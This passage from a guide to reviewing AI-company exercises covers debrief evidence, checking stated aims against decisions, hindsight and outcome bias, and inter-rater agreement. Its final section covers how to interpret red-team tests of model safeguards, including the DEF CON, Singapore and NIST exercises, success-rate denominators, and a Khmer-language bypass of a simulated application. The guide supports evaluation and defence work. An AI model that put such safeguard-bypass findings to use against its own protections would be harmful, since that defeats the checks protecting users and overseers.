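AI companies could easily have the same problem, since they can produce more logs and charts than an infantry platoon can. The facilitator should show an extract only when it bears on a decision the group has chosen to examine. Having two facilitators also helps. In many of the best Army reviews, one interrupted the other to add something. Salter and Klein want either facilitator, whatever their rank, to be free to step in when the other talks too much. A company that transcribes the debrief can also count the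 facilitator's questions, measure their share of the words, and show them the results before the next debrief.

### What the meta-analyses found

Two meta-analyses found that debriefing substantially improves performance on average. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) estimated the effect on task performance at d = 0.67. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an effect of d = 0.79 across several kinds of outcome.

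The number d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. Suppose duty teams who have not debriefed take an average of 60 minutes to cut off a model, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If d is 0.79, teams who have debriefed take about 16 minutes less on average. If the standard deviation were only 5 minutes, the same d would mean a difference of about 4 minutes.

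People often describe the 2013 result as a 25% improvement, as Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) do in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*. This is easy to misread as 25% faster or 25% fewer mistakes. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.67 puts the average person who debriefed ahead of about 75% of those who did not. The figure almost certainly comes from the 25 percentage points between that position and the middle. In the duty-team example, the same d would reduce the average time by 22% with the larger standard deviation and by less than 6% with the smaller one.

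Keiser and Arthur found that alignment and an objective record, such as a video, consistently strengthened the effect. Alignment means reviewing a team's work with the team and an individual's work with the individual. In the release exercise, the executives could discuss as a group how information reached them, while the safety lead reviewed the interpretation of the test result separately with an expert. Both discussions should use the logs.

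The effect of other features depended on the circumstances. Teams did best when they led their own reviews, and self-led reviews also worked well with objective records. Highly structured reviews were more effective than loose ones in the military, but structure made little difference in healthcare. Paul simplifies this to advice that structure doesn't matter, which overstates the original finding. She also reports that reviews longer than 20 minutes help individuals more than teams.

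A small randomised trial, *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, compared debriefs with and without a facilitator. Teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without one, although participants rated the facilitated debriefs as more effective. The trial had no group without a debrief, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. An AI company should still be cautious about dropping the facilitator, because a chief executive who attends a self-led review will probably end up leading it.

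ACU, an Australian university, gives the evidence in the 2013 meta-analysis a modest quality rating because the analysis mixed randomised with non-randomised studies and their results varied widely. According to Paul, Keiser and Arthur's larger figure covers satisfaction and confidence as well as knowledge, teamwork and task performance. The 2013 figure of 0.67 is therefore more relevant to an organiser who wants people to act differently.

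### Whether the benefit lasts

Few studies have followed people for long after a debrief. Muñoz and colleagues tried to do so with students who played a computer game about escaping from a burning high-rise building. The students played five rounds. After each of the last four, one group had a ten-minute review in pairs, with six set questions about what they had intended, what had happened, what had helped or hindered them and what they would do next. The others read unrelated literary passages. About 12 weeks later, 84 of the original 96 students returned for four more rounds, now set in a hotel instead of an office.

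| Round | Average score with reviews | Average score without reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before any review | 939 | 760 |
| 5, end of training | 1,407 | 1,293 |
| 6, about 12 weeks later | 1,301 | 1,271 |
| 9, the last round | 1,527 | 1,440 |

The students who had reviews lost more during the break and then recovered faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. They had also started well ahead by chance, and after adjusting for this, the researchers found no sign that reviews had made them improve faster even during the original training. So the experiment does not really show a benefit wearing off, because it found no clear benefit during training.

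The students who had reviews still rated their learning higher overall than the other group did. After the fifth round, they also agreed more strongly that they had a clear objective for the next session, with an average rating of 4.98 out of 5 compared with 4.12. An organiser who judges a debrief by its feedback forms could therefore conclude that it worked when performance had barely changed.

One experiment with 84 students does not outweigh two meta-analyses. It had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. Every student saw a score after each round, so even those without reviews received some feedback. The lasting benefit of debriefing may be real but small. Muñoz and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which anaesthetists debriefed after a simulated emergency. When researchers tested them again six to nine months later, their scores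 had improved by 3.5%, while a comparison group had not improved.

### Rare decisions about AI

It would be a mistake to apply these averages directly to an AI company's most important decisions. Paul notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training, where people can practise a task, discuss it and try it again. A student who learns to duck under the smoke can do so in the next round and score higher. A chief executive may have to decide only once in two years whether to release a dangerous model. By the next such decision, the model, the rivals and the safety lead may all be different, and nobody may know whether the earlier decision was right.

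One debrief also gives the chief executive only one example to learn from, and the lesson may be wrong. If the company lost its largest customer in the exercise because an adjudicator guessed that a delay would drive the customer away, the executives may become more reluctant to delay a real launch.

*“A debriefer must be neutral” and other debriefing myths* cites encouraging research from real work, which links clinical debriefs with more speaking up, shorter operations and fewer adverse events. But hospitals that make time for debriefs may also be better run in other ways, which could explain these results. Surgical teams can also use what they learned much sooner than a chief executive can, so the benefits may not carry over to executives.

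Debriefing is more likely to help with the parts of a rare decision that come up often, such as passing on the weaknesses of a test or reaching the right engineer on a weekend. Three months after the debrief, the company could check for improvement by running a half-hour drill with a different model and a different test, and seeing whether the test's false-alarm rate reaches the chief executive before the decision.

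## Checking stated aims against the decisions taken

Before an exercise, a chief executive may say that safety comes first. Reviewers can compare that statement with the chief executive's later decisions if someone recorded both at the time. The comparison produces a list of departures, meaning decisions that do not fit a stated aim, whether or not there was a good reason for them. For example, a company that delays a launch after an alarming test has departed from its launch date, even though most people would approve of the delay.

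### From dated aims to pairs

The comparison has five steps:

1. Collect the aims from the exercise plan, the participants' opening statements and the company's policies in force that day. Copy the exact words, with the date and the source.
2. List the decisions, including failures to decide. If the executives let a deadline pass, that goes on the list.
3. Pair each decision with every aim it bears on. An aim bears on a decision if one of the available options would have served it better than another.
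4. Classify each pair as consistent or as a departure. Two reviewers do this separately before they compare notes.
5. Look for the cause of every departure.

Reviewers need the dates so that they compare each decision only with aims stated before it. If the chief executive announces at 15:00 that the company will always put hospitals before customers, that aim applies to later decisions but not to one made at 14:32. Reviewers also need the version of each policy that applied on the day, because a company may have rewritten its launch policy since. If an aim is too vague to check, they should list it separately instead of guessing what it meant.

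The Army has long done something similar. *After Action Review (AAR) Guide for the Army Training Battle Simulation System* (Kaplan and Fallesen, 1986) has the chief controller of a computerised battle match each critical event with the training objectives it concerns. In its example, B Company attacks a position, meets unexpectedly heavy resistance and loses more than half its firepower. Scouts had reported the enemy build-up, but the staff did not process the report in time. The guide matches these events with objectives such as obtaining intelligence and coordinating the battalion's operations. It also separates what happened and how it happened from why it happened, which it treats as inference.

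The match shows which objectives an event concerns, but not whether the officers met them. Reviewers of an AI exercise have to judge that for every pair of event and objective.

Kaplan and Fallesen also let officers choose their own objectives from a list, and mention that people new to a post generally select most of the tasks available. Executives writing opening statements may well do the same and promise to protect the public, the launch date and every customer. It helps to ask them to rank their aims before they see the scenario, because otherwise almost any decision will depart from at least one of them.

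### Why a decision departed from an aim

A departure can have any of six causes, and each calls for a different correction.

| Cause | What the reviewers would find | What may need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Justified change | Something new came up after the company recorded the aim, and it was a good reason to act differently | Possibly the aim |
| Conflict between aims | No option served both aims, and nobody had ranked them | The ranking |
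| Missing information | The decision-maker lacked a fact that somebody else had | The route by which the fact should have travelled |
| Missing authority | Somebody knew what to do but had no power to order it | Who may give the order |
| Choice forced by the scenario | The players tried to do something else and the organisers refused, or the briefing ruled it out | The exercise |
| Aim that never guided conduct | The same people pass over the aim repeatedly, even when following it would cost little | The aim, or whatever rewards people for ignoring it |

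"Justified change" is the easiest label to abuse, since most people can think of a good reason for what they did when asked. Reviewers should therefore check that the decision-maker had the new fact before deciding, and that the reason appears in the decision record. A reason that first comes up in the debrief may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

A departure from a stated aim is justified if the company had ranked its aims and the decision followed that ranking. For example, if company policy puts safety above the launch date, an executive who delays the launch for safety reasons has made a justified change. If the company had never ranked the two, the delay exposes a conflict between aims, because the executive had to decide which mattered more. The executive may have chosen well, but the next person could choose differently, so the company still needs to rank them.

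The reviewers need evidence that the players wanted another option before calling a choice forced. Players who never asked for an outside expert, for example, cannot blame the organisers for failing to supply one. If the evidence supports none of the six causes, the reviewers should mark the departure as unexplained, even if they can think of a possible cause.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

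The last cause in the table comes from a distinction that Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew in *Theory in Practice* (1974), a book about how professionals learn. People's espoused theory is how they say, when asked, that they would act in a given situation. Their theory-in-use is the rule that governs what they do, and an observer has to infer it from their behaviour. The two can differ without dishonesty, because people are often unaware of their own theory-in-use.

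In the invented release exercise, the safety lead might write in an opening statement, "If I doubt a test, the chief executive will hear it from me," and then say nothing about the test's false alarms. This silence would fit the rule "never weaken a safety warning in front of the head of sales", but also "keep technical details away from executives" or "speak only when somebody asks me". Reviewers cannot tell from one silence which rule the lead followed, so they need to find occasions on which the rules would lead to different behaviour. For example, if the lead freely discusses the weaknesses of tests whenever the head of sales is away, the first rule becomes more likely.

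Argyris had managers write out a difficult conversation in one column and what they had thought but not said in a second. The reviewers could ask the safety lead to do this for the half hour before the decision to delay. The exercise takes little effort, and the second column may contain the rule in the lead's own words.

The popular remedy of reminding the safety lead of the stated aim will achieve little if the lead sincerely believes in it already but follows a different rule in practice. Because an observer can always find some rule that fits what a person did, the reviewers should write down the rule they suspect, predict what the person will do in the next drill, and check the prediction.

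### Hindsight bias

Reviewers usually know how an exercise ended, and this makes the ending look more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students short accounts of events they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence presenting one of the four outcomes as what had happened.

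On average, students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and most of the outcomes that students were told had happened had not. In every comparison, students gave an outcome better odds if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated the sentence's relevance at 5.78 out of 7 on average, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. A reviewer who knows that a model shut down a hospital may likewise focus on a worried remark that nobody had reason to notice at the time.

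In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. This barely helped, and the reported outcomes still gained 9.2 points. In the third experiment, which comes closest to a reviewer's job, students who knew the outcome guessed what other students, who did not know it, had answered. The reported outcomes gained 8.7 points.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these results and two failures. The successful study, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, both came from studies that also examined symptoms of depression. The bias is probably real, since researchers have also found it in many other settings, but there is no good reason to expect it to be exactly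 10 points in an exercise.

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias doesn't seem to prevent it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, reports that warnings have no discernible effect and suggests that helping people reconstruct their past perspective might work better. Reviewers can try this by reading the decision records in order and writing down, at each one, what a person with that briefing would have expected to happen next.

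Reviewers can also "consider the opposite", which means thinking of other explanations and other ways events could have gone. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes this method as effective. For the release exercise, a reviewer might suppose that the alarming test had been a false alarm and ask which clues would then have looked obvious. If the reviewer finds several, the executives faced a harder decision than the timeline suggests.

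Roese and Vohs discuss several other findings that affect how to organise a review:

- The bias grows with time, and they suggest that judgements may be most accurate within perhaps a few hours of an event, once emotions have settled. Reviewers could therefore classify the pairs that evening instead of the following week.
- In one experiment, people watched events unfold and later tried to recall how their confidence had grown. They remembered the pattern correctly but placed it too early. A reviewer may similarly be right that the warning signs added up, but wrong that they had done so by 14:32.
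- A computer animation of a road accident more than doubled the bias compared with text and a diagram. A company that wants to turn its logs into a dramatic replay should probably show reviewers the plain timeline first.
- Expertise seems to protect people mainly in fields with clear and frequent feedback, such as weather forecasting. Few people have released enough dangerous models to qualify.

### Outcome bias

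Even if reviewers work out exactly what the executives knew, they may rate a decision lower because it ended badly. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested for this by giving people all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the odds.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the doctor's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had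 not considered the outcome, and all four had rated successes higher on average.

The students might have suspected that a doctor knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, students rated his thinking at 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the $200 instead. Students gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid.

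Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) confirmed the basic result in a much larger study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. One would expect a larger effect, since the original students saw both endings and many said they had repeated their earlier ratings. Reviewers of an exercise also see only one ending, so the larger figures are probably the better guide. Participants who said that outcomes should not matter still showed an effect of 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

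Knowing the outcome of a decision can bias even people who assess others professionally. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions out of 10, with 5 or less meaning insufficient. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25, close to insufficient, when the same decision preceded a bad result.

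Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a clue that the decision was poor when the person judging it does not know everything the decision-maker knew. After a real accident, for example, it is sensible to ask whether somebody had a warning that never reached the files. The result of a simulation game is a much poorer clue, because it may come only from an adjudicator's opinion.

The best safeguard is for the reviewers to classify the pairs without knowing the results. The ruling comes last in the decision record, so the organisers can remove it from the reviewers' copy. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes a similar method in medical teaching, in which neither the teachers nor the students knew how a case ended before discussing it. In a game with several turns, later decisions reveal the results of earlier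 ones, so the reviewers should receive the records one at a time and commit to a classification before seeing the next.

Withholding the ending works only for reviewers who did not watch the exercise. If everyone available watched it, each reviewer can imagine a different ending instead. For example, they can ask whether they would still have called the delay a departure from the stated aims if the largest customer had agreed to wait. If their answer changes with the ending, they are judging the adjudicator's ruling rather than the decision.

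### Interviewing the person who decided

Records can show that the safety lead kept quiet, but they rarely show why. In 1989, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues described the critical decision method, which they had developed for interviewing people about how they made their decisions. They had used it with experienced fire commanders, who often found it hard to explain how they knew what to do.

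The interviewer goes over one incident four times with the person involved. On the first pass, the person tells the story without interruption. On the second, they build a timeline together and mark each point at which the person made a decision or could have acted differently. On the third, the interviewer takes those points one by one and asks what the person saw and heard, what they wanted to achieve and expected to happen, and whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one. On the last pass, the interviewer changes the facts and asks what the person would have done then.

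For the safety lead, the last pass may be the most useful. The interviewer could ask, "What if the head of sales had been out of the room?" and "What if the launch form had asked for the false-alarm rate?" A lead who would have spoken up without the head of sales there may have been worried about that person. A lead who would have spoken up only if the form had asked may never have thought the false alarms concerned the chief executive. The interviewer should ask both questions in the same tone, so that the lead can't tell which answer is welcome.

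Klein's fire commanders often said that they had not compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that would probably work and carried it out. A decision record that lists only one option therefore does not prove carelessness, especially when an experienced person had little time. It is more worrying when an executive with a whole afternoon considers only one option for a problem nobody has seen before.

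Interviews still depend on memory, so the interviewer should show the person the notes from the time, but only after the person has first given their account, so that any differences are visible. A proper interview takes much longer than a question in the debrief, so there is reason to reserve it for departures that the records cannot explain. An AI agent's stated reasons need different checks.

### A worked example with 20 pairs

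Suppose two reviewers match the aims to the decisions in the release exercise and get 20 pairs. They agree that 11 are consistent. For instance, the launch policy requires the company to resolve every severe test result before launch, and the decision to delay fits that. For each of the other nine, at least one reviewer marks the decision as a departure from the aim.

| Stated aim and its source | Decision | Who marked a departure | After discussion |
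|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on the announced date (chief executive's opening statement) | Delay the launch by two weeks | Both | Justified |
| Spend no more on testing this model (budget) | Repeat the hospital-network test | Both | Justified |
| Keep results within the safety team until the report is final (information policy) | Show the executives the first result | Both | Justified |
| Have an outside firm check severe results (launch policy) | Decide without an outside check | Both | Forced by the scenario |
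| Ask the model's engineers about severe results (launch policy) | Decide without asking them | Both | Forced by the scenario |
| "If I doubt a test, the chief executive will hear it from me" (safety lead's opening statement) | Say nothing about the false alarms | Both | Unexplained |
| Report anything that could change a launch decision (launch policy) | Say nothing about the false alarms | First only | Unexplained |
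| Keep the largest customer (head of sales' opening statement) | Delay the launch by two weeks | First only | Consistent |
| Hear every objection before deciding (chief executive's opening statement) | Delay despite the head of sales' objection | Second only | Consistent |

The record contains a reason for each of the three justified departures. The test result arrived after the chief executive had promised to keep to the date and the company had set its budget, and the launch policy ranks above both the promise and the budget. The final test report was due after the launch, so waiting for it would have defeated its purpose.

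The two forced departures are faults in the exercise. The players asked to speak to an outside firm and to the engineers, but the organisers refused because they had assigned nobody to those roles. The reviewers therefore can't tell whether the executives would have listened.

The reviewers then settle the disputed pairs. The second reviewer had not marked the silence as a breach of the launch policy because the executives would probably have delayed anyway. But the policy covers anything that *could* change a decision, so the reviewers agree to keep the pair as a departure. The first reviewer had marked the delay as a failure to keep the largest customer, having seen the customer cancel at 14:50. The decision record shows that the executives expected the customer to wait, so the first reviewer's judgment reflected outcome bias, and the reviewers drop the pair. They also drop the last pair,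 because the chief executive had promised only to hear objections, not to agree with them.

Seven departures remain. Three are justified, two forced by the scenario and two unexplained.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Before their discussion, the reviewers' classifications looked like this:

| | Second reviewer: departure | Second reviewer: consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: departure | 6 | 2 | 8 |
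| First reviewer: consistent | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

They agreed on 6 + 11 = 17 of the 20 pairs, a rate of 0.85. Some of this agreement may be due to chance, because two people who marked pairs at random would also agree quite often, especially if both called most pairs consistent. Statisticians usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960.

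The first reviewer marked 8 of the 20 pairs as departures (0.40) and the second marked 7 (0.35). If they had marked the same numbers of pairs at random, on average they would both have chosen "departure" for 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 of the pairs and "consistent" for 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.14 + 0.39 = 0.53.

Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

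κ = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.32 / 0.47 ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Many researchers would call 0.68 "substantial", but such labels are only a convention.

Kappa is also very unstable with only 20 pairs. It would have been 0.79 if the second reviewer had also marked the breach of the launch policy, and 0.57 if that reviewer had instead missed one of the six agreed departures. A rough 95% interval is about 0.35 to 1, and even that assumes the pairs are independent, although several involve the same decision to delay.

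Kappa mainly shows whether the written rules for classifying pairs are clear enough for two people to apply. A high kappa does not mean that the reviewers were right. If both had watched the customer cancel, they might have agreed that the delay failed the customer, and kappa would have gone up. The reviewers should calculate kappa before they discuss their answers, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

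### Why 35 per cent and 10 per cent are different findings

Seven of the 20 pairs (35%) ended as departures. Two of these (10% of all pairs) were unexplained, meaning that nobody yet knows why people acted against what they or their company had said. Writing that "the executives departed from their stated aims in 35% of cases" would mislead most readers, because the seven departures also include a sensible delay and two choices that the organisers imposed.

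A low departure rate isn't necessarily good, either. Suppose the executives had launched on time and skipped the second test. Keeping to the announced date and the budget would have removed two departures, and breaking the rule about severe results would have added one. The rate would have fallen from 35% to 30%, even though the decision would have been far more dangerous.

The percentages also depend on how the reviewers divide up the aims. Both unexplained departures concern the same silence, counted once against the safety lead's own promise and once against the launch policy. Treating the promise and the policy as one aim would leave one unexplained departure in 19 pairs, about 5%. Adding 20 routine aims that everyone met would halve the original 35% and 10%. Leaving out the two forced pairs would give 5 departures in 18 pairs (28%) and 2 unexplained departures (11%).

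With this much room for choice, a percentage should always be reported with the list it is based on. The useful finding here is that the safety lead knew the test often gave false alarms and had promised to pass on such doubts, but did not. Nobody has established why. A company that wants to compare its departure rate between exercises needs to fix the rules for dividing aims beforehand. Even then, a different scenario may make some aims much harder to keep.

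### Whether role-play reveals what people would do

A sceptic could accept all of these classifications and still argue that the comparison shows only how people behave in front of reviewers. Nobody in the release exercise lost a customer or a bonus. The executives knew that observers were writing everything down, and delaying the release was an easy way to look responsible when a delay had no real consequences.

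There is some evidence that role-play helps predict real decisions. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Kesten Green compared ways of predicting what the parties in six conflicts had decided. Unaided judgement was right in 28% of forecasts, and game theorists were right in 37%. When groups acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. However, the conflicts involved separate parties with opposing interests, which may suit role-play better than a decision inside one company. Green's participants also had no reputation to protect in the roles they played, while executives in an AI exercise are usually playing themselves.

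The objection that people may act differently outside an exercise is strongest when the results are flattering. If executives hold back a dangerous model in an exercise, they have shown that they know what a responsible company would do. They may do something else when a rival is about to launch and investors are pressing them. A report should therefore say that the executives delayed the launch in the exercise, not that the company would delay a real one.

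The objection that people behave differently in an exercise is weaker when the results are unflattering. The safety lead had every reason to look good in front of the observers and still kept quiet. Real pressure would probably not have made it easier to speak. The lead may not have taken the exercise seriously, which is worth asking about in the interview. Some faults hardly depend on motivation. If nobody in the room has the phone number of the engineer who controls access, nobody will have it in a real emergency either.

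The reviewers could also test the conclusion outside the exercise by checking the files from the company's last few real launches to see whether the executives received the false-alarm rate of each important test before they decided. If they did every time, the silence in the exercise may have been specific to that day. If none of the files includes a false-alarm rate, the company has the same problem in its real launches, however artificial the exercise was.

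## Reviewing red-team tests of AI systems

A live red-team test usually produces a number, such as how many attempts got past a safeguard. People can easily quote or misread these numbers.

Suppose the company in the release exercise adds a safeguard to stop customers from using its model against hospital networks. A red team tries to get past it 200 times and never succeeds, and the safety lead tells the executives that "the safeguard withstood 200 attacks". After confirming that the testers kept to their written mandate, a reviewer has seven more things to check.

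| What to check | What the reviewer finds | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The team tested a version from three weeks before launch | Later training may have weakened the safeguard |
| Safeguards switched on | A filter checked every answer, but large customers can turn it off | The result does not apply to those customers |
| Testers' skills and time | Ten security engineers made 20 attempts each over two days | Criminals may have months |
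| Harms covered | Every attempt concerned hospitals and was in English | Nobody tried power stations or other languages |
| Rule for a success | Only a complete, working attack counted | Partial help may be enough for an expert |
| Severity scale | There was none | A near miss and a flat refusal look the same |
| Reproducibility | The testers tried each prompt once | The same prompt might work the second time |

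The test is still useful, but the safety lead should have written only that ten engineers, working in English over two days, could not get a complete attack on a hospital out of an earlier version with the filter on.

Published tests often have similar gaps. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had people from across Asia-Pacific test four language models for cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives exact versions for three of them but lists the fourth only as Claude 3.5, a name that Anthropic used for more than one model. The US Defense Department did not name any of the three models in its pilot. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) reports that a spokesperson said the organisers had masked them to prevent bias. This is a good reason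 to hide the names from testers, as Singapore also did, but if the names stay secret afterwards, nobody outside can repeat the test or tell whether it covered the model they use.

### Matching the testers to the question

The Defense Department ran its pilot with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts used fictional patients to test how the models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice. A clinician may notice that a summary has left out an allergy, which a hacker could easily miss, but would probably be much less help in finding out whether an intruder could steal the records.

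The 54 in-person participants in Singapore's exercise came from nine countries. They were experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and few knew much about AI. The organisers wanted to find bias in everyday use, so they told the testers to behave like ordinary users. The results are therefore poor evidence of how the models would respond to someone determined to misuse them.

Organisers who want skilled attackers can hold a qualifying round. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Humane Intelligence ran alongside a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers chose the red team for a later event at the CAMLIS security conference from the 30 highest scorers. Selecting skilled attackers is a sensible way to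 find faults, but their success rate would greatly overstate how often an average person succeeds.

Reviewers should check whether testers described as "independent" are independent. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026), about an AI assistant for people who care for older adults, defines red teaming as a process carried out by "independent evaluators". Just below the definition, NORC discloses that the testers were five of its own staff.

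### Deciding what counts as a success

NIST's ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) pilot had an unusually good rule for counting failures. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues explain that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. The tasks stood in for more serious ones; a spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information. NIST tested the applications with a fixed list of prompts, red teamers and people using them normally.

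Under the rule in NIST's pilot report (2025), an application fails if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. Without the second condition, a meal planner could get a perfect score while refusing to discuss food. The company should likewise count its safeguard as failing if it refuses to help a hospital's own staff protect their network.

In Singapore's 2024 challenge, testers submitted model answers they thought were biased, and trained annotators decided whether each was harmful. The share the annotators accepted varied a lot between countries and languages. In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester objected that this lacked regional inclusivity, but IMDA notes that many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

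Singapore's second challenge avoided these arguments because success was a matter of fact. Participants tried to extract a "flag", a secret that the organisers had planted in a simulated application. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that over 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part. However, the method only detects failures the organisers thought to plant, and it doesn't show how harmful a real leak would be.

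If an AI system helps judge a test, its verdicts can influence the human judges. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint test of AI agents by several countries' AI safety institutes, in which the organisers kept the AI judge's assessments off the sheet that human annotators used. Reviewers should ask for the same separation, especially since AI judges can give different verdicts on a second run.

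The Singapore annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some wondered whether a sliding scale would work better. For the hospital safeguard, the company could use three levels of severity, as long as it writes them down before the test:

- **Low:** general information that any textbook contains.
- **Medium:** help that would save an expert some work.
- **High:** a complete attack that a beginner could carry out.

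The review should record effort separately from severity. NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and how hard it had been on a scale from 1 to 5. A severe fault that took a week to find and a minor one that anyone could find by accident need different responses, and a single combined score would hide the difference.

### Why a success rate needs a denominator

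The best-known early public exercise took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model and could attempt 21 kinds of challenge. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 2,702 accepted submissions, which gives three very different success rates:

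| Accepted submissions as a share of | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything participants submitted | 6,384 | 42.3% |
| Conversations | 17,469 | 15.5% |
| Messages | 164,208 | 1.6% |

People normally submit an answer only if they think they have succeeded, so the 42.3% partly measures how well participants judged their own work. The rate per conversation is closer to the chance of success in one sitting. The slides give 45.39% as the share of submissions accepted, which does not match their totals. ITPro Today reported a 76% success rate for getting the models to produce faulty maths, but this too was a share of submissions, so it does not show how often the models got sums wrong.

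The same problem affects newer exercises. In ARIA, annotators recorded 964 answers on whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in 111 cases. In the other 223, they made no determination because of an earlier answer. The violation rate is 19% of all the answers, 25% without the 223, and 29% of the yes and no answers alone. In a separate set of answers that NIST calls "calibrated", it is 18% (49 of 267). None of these is a red-team success rate, because the answers also cover the fixed prompts and normal use, and some conversations received more than one answer.

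In Singapore, annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 submissions from the in-person event and 1,887 of 3,104 from a virtual round with 308 participants, about 60% each time. This rate does not measure an ordinary user's chance of getting a biased answer, which depends on how many prompts produced nothing worth submitting. The in-person average of about 30 successes per person fits 45 testers better than 54 participants, probably because the larger count includes one annotator from each of the nine countries.

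Singapore's scoring affected the results as well. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the in-person successes took only one prompt. But testers earned three points for a success that took one prompt and one point for a success that took three, so they had a strong reason to keep conversations short. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes, but this figure doesn't show how often attempts in those languages succeeded. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the figure. It treats the findings as indicative and warns against directly comparing the models, because testers gave each one different prompts.

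Defense Department officials announced more than 800 findings, about four per participant, but did not say how many attempts produced them, so the rate of findings is unknown. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) quotes the officials' description of the findings as "potential", so some may not hold up under closer examination. The spokesperson mentioned demographic bias and gave few other details. The Department's plan to use the work to build benchmark datasets and a playbook for other military offices is reasonable, but a hospital deciding whether to use one of these models would learn very little from the total.

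### What 0 successes in 200 attempts can show

The result of the hospital test, 0 successes in 200 attempts, does not mean that the chance of success is zero. The red team may have been unlucky. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 200 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. To find the 95% upper bound, a reviewer looks for the value of *p* that would make such a run happen only 5% of the time:

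(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. Some software reports 1.8% because it calculates a two-sided interval, which uses 2.5% instead of 5%.

If the true success rate were 1.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, the red team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

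The bound also applies only if future attempts resemble the ones in the test. The red team worked in English on an earlier version, so the 1.5% does not cover a customer who writes in Khmer to the version on sale. IMDA reports that a participant in its 2026 challenge needed 58 techniques and over an hour to extract data from an application in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This was one comparison on a simulated application, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is, but it is a good reason not to apply an English result to other languages.

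### When one tester makes many attempts

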